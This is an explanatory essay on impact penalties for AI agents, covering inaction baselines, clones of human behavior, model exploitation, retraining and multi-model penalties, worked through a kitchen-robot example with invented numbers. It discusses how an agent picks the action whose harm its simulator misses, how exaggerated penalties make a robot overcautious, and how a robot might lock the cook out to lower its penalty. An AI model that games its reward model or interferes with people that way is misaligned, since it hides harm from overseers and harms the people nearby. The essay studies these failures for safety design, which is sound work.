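The cleanest data would come from making the robot pause at random moments, which is the intervention do(nothing), and recording what people do. One-minute pauses would cover one-minute rollouts, and keeping the robot idle for whole shifts on randomly chosen days would cover a baseline that begins with the shift. None of the impact penalty proposals described here includes such measurements.

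### When doing nothing is dangerous

A no-action baseline is most natural for something like a cleaning robot, which can stop at almost any time without causing trouble. Lindner and colleagues point out that for a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. This problem affects stepwise inaction most, because its baseline at every step is what would happen if the agent let go of the controls. Full inaction has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

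In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues described how this affects the penalty. When an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car is already wrecked in the baseline.

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events the agent didn't cause. This is reasonable for the sushi, which the person would eat with or without the agent, but much harder to defend for a car that the agent has brought up to speed. The coffee example shows that a disastrous default can also hide ordinary side effects.

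An unsafe baseline also makes human reactions hard to model. The clone would have to predict how a passenger and the surrounding drivers respond when a car stops steering at highway speed, and driving logs contain very few examples of this. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the baseline could be to follow the road instead. This is safer, and logs contain many examples of people reacting to cars that do it. Both groups acknowledge the difficulty that someone has to work out a suitable default for each kind of task.

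Lindner and colleagues raise the related objection that an inaction rollout doesn't let an agent that has jumped prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead. For a robot handing a tray to a nurse, that would mean simulating the rest of the handover rather than a robot that freezes with its grip half open. The robot's own working records would then cover at least the branch that contains the action.

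### Penalties that take other people into account

Other proposals bring people into the penalty without simulating their responses in as much detail as the recommender penalty did.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for leaving the world in a good state for others. The agent finishes its task first, and only then do the others act. It has a list of possible *value functions*, each of which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onward, and a probability P(V) for each. One version of the reward adds, when the agent finishes in state s_end, a term proportional to

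Σ P(V) × min(V(s_end), V(s_0))

This rule uses the starting state as its baseline. The agent loses reward for making someone's prospects worse than they were at the start, but gains nothing for improving them. In one test, agents play with a doll and leave it somewhere for the next agent. Under this rule, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it closer to most of the others would take it further from one of them.

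The human model here is a single number for each state, the person's expected reward. Estimating it requires predicting what they will do. If the agent has left by the time the person arrives, the model doesn't need to predict how they would respond to a machine, whether active or idle. A clone trained on records without the agent could then supply these values, as long as the agent leaves behind situations people have encountered before. Alamdari and colleagues say that a household robot working while the residents are out would roughly fit this arrangement, but that most of the real world doesn't. They leave open how to obtain a realistic set of value functions.

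They also tested a version in which both agents act at once. Both need the only key to a workshop, and the second agent follows a fixed script. If the key is missing, it goes to one of the places where agents leave the key and waits. The first agent scores −24 if it keeps the key and −25 if it returns it. The second scores −123 if the first keeps the key and −33 if the first returns it. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90, so the first returns it even if it gives the second's reward a weight of only about 1/90. The script doesn't let the second agent ask for the key back or remember next time who kept it, as a person might.

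*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumption. It describes a robot chef in a shared student kitchen that should leave some milk for the others. The model treats the students as part of the environment, with fixed policies, and does not represent their actions explicitly. One variant uses no value functions and rewards the robot according to which tasks the students could still start. This variant requires the designer to know what the students might want to do and what each task requires, but not how they will react to the robot.

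Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, combine a stepwise inaction penalty with a reward for helping. Their agent learns how valuable different states are for many randomly generated goals. The penalty is the average loss in value from its action, compared with doing nothing. The reward for helping applies the same learned values to the other person's situation:

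average of [Q_i(other's state, action) − Q_i(other's state, nothing)]

where Q_i is the value for goal i. They tested this in grid worlds based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a drowning child. In one world, rescuing the trapped person required a detour. The agent made the rescue in 99.8% of episodes with the extra reward and never without it.

The trapped person never moves, so the tests involve no human reactions. The method also assumes that a situation is as good or bad for the person as it would be for the agent. This is true in the vat, because the agent gets stuck there too. It is less likely to be true for a nurse behind a stationary robot, who can climb over it, shove it aside or find whoever is responsible for it.

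## How wrong reactions change an impact penalty

An impact penalty compares a simulated future where the agent acts with one where it stays idle, so a clone that reacts wrongly in either future can distort the penalty. The derivation below does not come from any published penalty, and its numbers are invented.

### Two errors in one penalty

Suppose a robot shares a kitchen with a cook, and a pan of oil is heating on the stove. If the robot does nothing, the cook turns off the burner in time in 90% of cases. If the robot wipes the counter beside the stove, without ever touching the stove, the cook sometimes assumes that the robot is watching the pan and leaves the room, and the figure falls to 60%.

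Let q be the probability that the cook keeps the kitchen safe. A simple penalty is

penalty = max(0, q_idle − q_act)

or 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for the wiping. In practice, both probabilities come from the clone, which may be wrong by e_idle in one branch and e_act in the other. Before the floor at zero, the clone's difference is

(q_idle + e_idle) − (q_act + e_act) = (q_idle − q_act) + (e_idle − e_act)

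The error in the penalty is therefore the error in the idle branch minus the error in the action branch, so equal errors cancel. A clone whose estimates are 0.2 too low in both branches still gives the correct penalty, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The clone can mispredict how careful cooks are, as long as it correctly predicts how much the robot's action changes their behavior.

Errors in the reaction itself don't cancel. In the last row of this table, the robot opens a drawer, which has no effect on real cooks (0.9 in both branches), but the simulated cook freezes:

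| Clone | q_idle | q_act | Penalty with floor at zero | Penalty as absolute difference | True penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts as people do | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ignores the robot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Freezes in front of an idle robot | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Freezes at a harmless action | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The second and third clones both remove the penalty, one through an error in the action branch and the other through an error in the idle branch. The fourth creates a large penalty where none is warranted.

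The main alternative to the floor, which penalizes only losses, is the absolute difference, which penalizes every change. Krakovna and colleagues describe the absolute difference as part of *attainable utility*, a measure that compares how much reward the agent could earn under many different reward functions. A designer can use the floor or the absolute difference with either measure.

Switching to the absolute difference doesn't help with the clone that ignores the robot. With the clone that freezes in front of an idle robot, it produces a penalty of 0.1, but only because the clone wrongly rates wiping as safer than idling. Suppose the robot could instead fetch a plate, which is harmless, and the clone correctly gives that action 0.9. The penalty for fetching the plate is then |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4, four times the penalty for wiping. With the floor, both actions have a penalty of zero, so the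 robot has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

### Side effects that run through people

A clone that ignores the robot can still register some side effects. Suppose that while wiping, the robot also drops a cloth over the burner's knob. Let q_same be the probability of a safe kitchen if the robot does this but the cook behaves as if it were idle. Then

q_idle − q_act = (q_idle − q_same) + (q_same − q_act)

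The first bracket is the direct effect of the cloth, and the second is the effect of the cook's reaction to the robot. If q_same is 0.8 and q_act is still 0.6, the true penalty of 0.3 is made up of 0.1 for the cloth and 0.2 for the cook leaving. If the clone's predictions don't account for the robot, its q_act equals q_same, and the calculated penalty is only 0.1.

A clone that doesn't react to the robot is the most serious problem for a penalty based on a clone. The designer wants to know how the robot affects the people around it, and such a clone hides the side effects that come from people changing their behavior. A clone without memory, like those in Overcooked, has a milder form of this problem. It may react to a robot standing in its way, but not to having relied on that robot to watch the stove for a month.

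A clone that doesn't react can also make the penalty too large. If the robot leaves the fridge open, a real cook usually shuts it. A simulated cook who never responds to the robot leaves it open, so the penalty includes food that wouldn't have spoiled with a real cook. This mistake makes the robot overcautious, which is easier to notice than a hidden side effect that makes the robot look better than it is.

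### Why an agent finds the clone's blind spots

An agent trained against a clone chooses actions by their simulated score, and a missed side effect raises that score. Suppose the robot has ten equally quick ways to do a job, each with a true penalty of 0.3. The clone produces the correct penalty for nine and a penalty of zero for the tenth. Its average error is only 0.03, but the robot always chooses the tenth.

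A slower method without side effects earns 9 points, while the other ten earn 10 before the penalty, which has a weight of 10. The slower method is actually the best, with 9 points against 10 − 3 = 7. But the clone's reaction leaves the tenth method with the full 10 points, so the robot uses that one. If the clone had exaggerated the tenth method's penalty instead, the robot would have chosen the slower method.

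Engineers call this *model exploitation*. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) defines it as an optimizer finding the situations where an imperfect model is too optimistic. *RENEW* (2026) still calls it the central vulnerability of training agents in learned models.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if the training data rarely include an action, the model may badly overestimate how good that action is, which encourages the agent to take it. Their bound on the resulting loss grows with the largest ratio between how often the new agent takes an action in some situation and how often the data contain that action in that situation. In the example of the robot that stopped in doorways, the ratio was 0.40/0.02 = 20. If the data contained no stops, the ratio would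 be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

There is some evidence that agents can learn to exploit simulated users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service agents with a language model playing the customer. One agent practiced with a highly predictable customer and another with a more varied one. The first earned higher rewards in training. But when a different language model played the customer, the first agent's score on shopping tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with the original customer stayed high. The second agent held up better with the new customer and eventually overtook the first. All the customers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have done with people.

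Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with people, who liked the role-player's assistant no better than the original but preferred the clone's assistant to it. Both assistants had improved by similar amounts with their own simulators. The role-player's assistant had raised its average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, and the clone's assistant from 60.9 to 82.5. A developer who saw only these scores could not have told which assistant people would prefer to the original.

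Agents don't always exploit errors in their learned models. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), an agent trained on short rollouts earned about as much in the actual environment as its learned model predicted. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to use but gave worse results, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task. It suggests that a short planning horizon and replanning at every step helped. These results favor the stepwise baseline, which uses short rollouts, over full inaction.

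Results with real people are also encouraging. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018) trained a chatbot's policy on a model learned from about 500,000 recorded transitions. The policy did not appear to overfit the model, and it performed well with users in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Carroll and colleagues also found that practicing with a clone helped Overcooked agents when they played with people.

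In all these studies, researchers could compare predicted rewards or scores with what the agent achieved in testing. An impact penalty is harder to check, because once the robot has acted, nobody can observe what the cook would have done if the robot had stayed idle. The hidden harm may not lower the robot's task reward either, as when the robot wipes the counter perfectly while the cook wanders off.

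### Retraining on the current agent's data

*Dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, is a standard way of correcting a clone where its errors matter. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it for clones that drift into situations the human expert never encountered:

1. Train a clone on the expert's records.
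2. Let the clone act, and have the expert say what they would do in each situation it reaches.
3. Add those answers to the records, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat.

An ordinary clone with an error rate of ε can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. With DAgger, the number grows roughly in proportion to Tε if the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. If ε is 2% and T is 50, the ordinary clone could make a mistake at every step, while a clone trained with DAgger would make about one in total.

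When the clone represents a cook, the cook is the expert. A developer could show cooks the situations that come up in simulation and ask how they would respond, but people may not do what they say. It would be better to put the current robot in a real kitchen and record what happens. This is closer to the version that Ross and Bagnell developed two years later, in which the learner models the whole system around the agent, including the cook in this case.

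In that version, half of each round's data comes from the current agent and half from a separate source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations. The even split keeps the model from fitting the current agent's most frequent actions at the expense of the exploration data. In a helicopter simulation, agents trained this way hovered and performed a stunt better than agents trained on a single batch of data. An earlier algorithm that used expert data only in the first round stopped improving after early gains, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to a lack of exploration.

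Records of the current robot at work provide data on only the action branch of an impact penalty, and correcting that branch alone can make the penalty less accurate. The pessimistic clone gave 0.7 for the idle branch and 0.4 for the action branch, so its penalty of 0.3 was right. After retraining on the wiping robot, it correctly gives 0.6 for the action branch but may still give 0.7 for the idle branch. The penalty would then fall to 0.1, even though the clone has become more accurate.

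*On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Lefarov, 2021) describes a related method with the same limitation. The method uses real data to correct a model's predictions for what the agent currently does, and relies on the learned model only to predict how the results of other actions would differ. This greatly improved several learning systems on simulated robots. But an impact penalty measures the difference between the results of two actions, and the method still uses the learned model to predict that difference.

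Retraining also corrects missed harms more readily than exaggerated ones. If the clone misses a harm, the robot takes the harmful action, and the next round of data may reveal the harm. But the robot avoids actions whose harm the clone exaggerates, as in the drawer example, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Using the exploration half of the data for idle periods and avoided actions would address both this problem and the missing idle branch. The guarantee for the helicopter method still wouldn't apply, because it assumes the penalty for each action is known, and here the penalty is itself a prediction.

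### When people change with each update

Every update to the robot can also change how people behave, which makes the latest data out of date. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies this loop in general. Repeated retraining converges if people's behavior shifts only mildly in response to the deployed model. The resulting model fits the behavior it produces, but another model might have given better results overall.

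Two studies examine the loop in robot navigation, using a safety margin around each person's predicted path. The margin should be wide enough to contain the real path a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) recalculate the margin after each round from data gathered with the current controller. This raised success rates by up to 9.6% in simulations with two or three moving agents. They prove that the process converges if a change in the data leads to a smaller change in the next round.

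Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want the margin to hold in every round, including the early ones. One of their tests uses a predictor much like the clone that ignores the robot. A simulated pedestrian moves away from a car, but the predictor leaves out this reaction. The researchers compared several ways of setting the margin:

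- A margin based on data without interaction almost never contained the pedestrian's path once the car was driving.
- Recalculating the margin from the previous round's data also failed almost completely in the early rounds, because the car had changed its plan since then. It recovered once the plan stabilized.
- Recalculating the margin and adding an allowance for the latest change of plan worked in every round. This margin settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the one based on data without interaction.

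The allowance is the size of the change in the car's plan multiplied by the most that such a change could affect the pedestrian. In a second test, with simulated quadcopters, even the simpler margins avoided collisions. The researchers think this is because the other quadcopters had trained in a group where everyone avoided collisions, so they reacted little to changes in one agent's plan.

These experiments are relevant to the action branch because they apply predictions from one working policy to the next. A designer could treat "do nothing" as the next policy and add an allowance for it. But an idle robot differs from a working one at almost every step, so the allowance might be too large to be useful. The designer would also need a limit on how strongly real people react, which is much harder to establish than the formula for a simulated pedestrian.

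### Trials with an idle agent and random actions

Researchers could measure q_idle directly in the kitchen by using the random pauses and idle shifts suggested earlier for the hospital robot. For safety, they could use a burner that only looks hot.

With 100 trials, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Another 100 trials with the robot wiping the counter would give an estimated penalty of 0.3, give or take 0.11, which is precise enough to show that a clone that predicts no effect is wrong.

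Changes in the risk of rare accidents are harder to detect. If an action raises the risk of a fire from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a standard test would need about 23,500 trials in each branch to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Researchers would instead have to measure something more common that leads to fires, such as how often the cook leaves a hot pan unattended.

Trials in which the robot does nothing don't show how people react to its actions. To learn this, the robot could choose at random among several apparently harmless actions, including doing nothing. This provides data on both branches, acting and doing nothing, under the same conditions. Choosing at random also rules out a hidden common cause of the robot's action and people's behavior. If a clone wrongly freezes when the robot opens a drawer, the trials would soon produce data that contradict it.

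The helicopter experiments offer some support for small random variations. Two of the three sources of exploration data that Ross and Bagnell tried included slight random noise, and their method eventually worked well with all three. When the helicopter learned to hover from a single batch of data, only one of the three sources gave good results. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* reports that planning with a learned model succeeds when the data contain a broad range of actions and situations. But these tests involved machines and objects, which don't become suspicious of a robot that behaves oddly. A cook who notices the robot acting at random may watch the stove more closely, which would raise q_act. Randomizing only a small share of the robot's actions would reduce this problem, but collecting the data would take longer.

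It's also hard to know which actions are harmless. Wiping a counter seems safe, but it can be dangerous because of a reaction the designer may not have foreseen, so these trials need someone nearby who can step in. Clearly dangerous actions can't be tried at all, so the clone's predictions for them will still depend on how well it generalizes from milder ones.

### The largest penalty over several human models

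Instead of relying on one clone, a designer can calculate the penalty with several plausible human models and use the largest result:

penalty = max over models of max(0, q_idle − q_act)

For the wiping, the first three clones in the table give penalties of 0.3, 0 and 0, so the robot receives the largest, 0.3, which is correct. Taking the largest penalty covers errors in both branches, but only if at least one model contains the right reaction. Ten clones trained on the same records may all ignore the robot, and the penalty would then be zero. The models therefore need to differ in their assumptions. One might treat the robot as a colleague, another as furniture, and a third might assume that the cook trusts it completely.

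Each model has to supply both the idle branch and the action branch. Suppose one model gives 0.95 in both branches and another gives 0.55 in both, so neither predicts any effect. Comparing the first model's idle branch with the second's action branch would produce a penalty of 0.4, only because the models make different predictions about how careful cooks are.

This approach can make the robot too cautious. If one model predicts that the cook will freeze when the robot opens a drawer, that action gets a penalty of 0.5 whatever the other models predict. Adding models can raise the penalty but never lower it, and with enough of them, every action may have too high a penalty for the robot to take. Someone has to decide which models are plausible, and trials with real people can help by ruling some out.

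Research on learned models gives indirect support for using more than one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes estimating a model's uncertainty as the usual defense against exploitation, and *Dream-MPC* notes that using a group of models can reduce the problem further. In the pedestrian experiment, only the margin that allowed for the largest possible reaction held in every round. Such caution needn't be permanent. In the quadcopter test, the margin shrank from 8 meters to about 1 meter as data accumulated, and the agent's performance improved.

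### Treating uncovered actions as unknown

The most cautious option is to distrust the clone's prediction for any action missing from its records. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* suggests a general version of this for when a model's uncertainty is unavailable, which is to model the distribution of the training data and keep the optimizer within it. For the kitchen robot, this could mean giving unfamiliar actions the maximum penalty or having the robot ask a person first. This approach guards against exploitation in the action branch, as long as the check can recognize an unfamiliar situation. Like the checks for rare driving maneuvers, it would miss a frequent action with a hidden common cause.

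The rule is much less useful when the idle branch is the one without records, because every action's penalty depends on that branch. Suppose trials have established that q_act is 0.6 for the wiping, but nobody knows q_idle. The true penalty could then be anything from 0 to 0.4.

Setting q_idle to 1, the worst case, makes the penalty 1 − q_act. The robot would then be penalized for every danger in the kitchen, including those it didn't cause, and might reduce its penalty by locking the cook out. The no-action baseline was meant to prevent that kind of interference. A developer who can run only a few trials should probably start with the idle robot, since a single estimate of q_idle improves the penalty for every action the robot might take in that situation.
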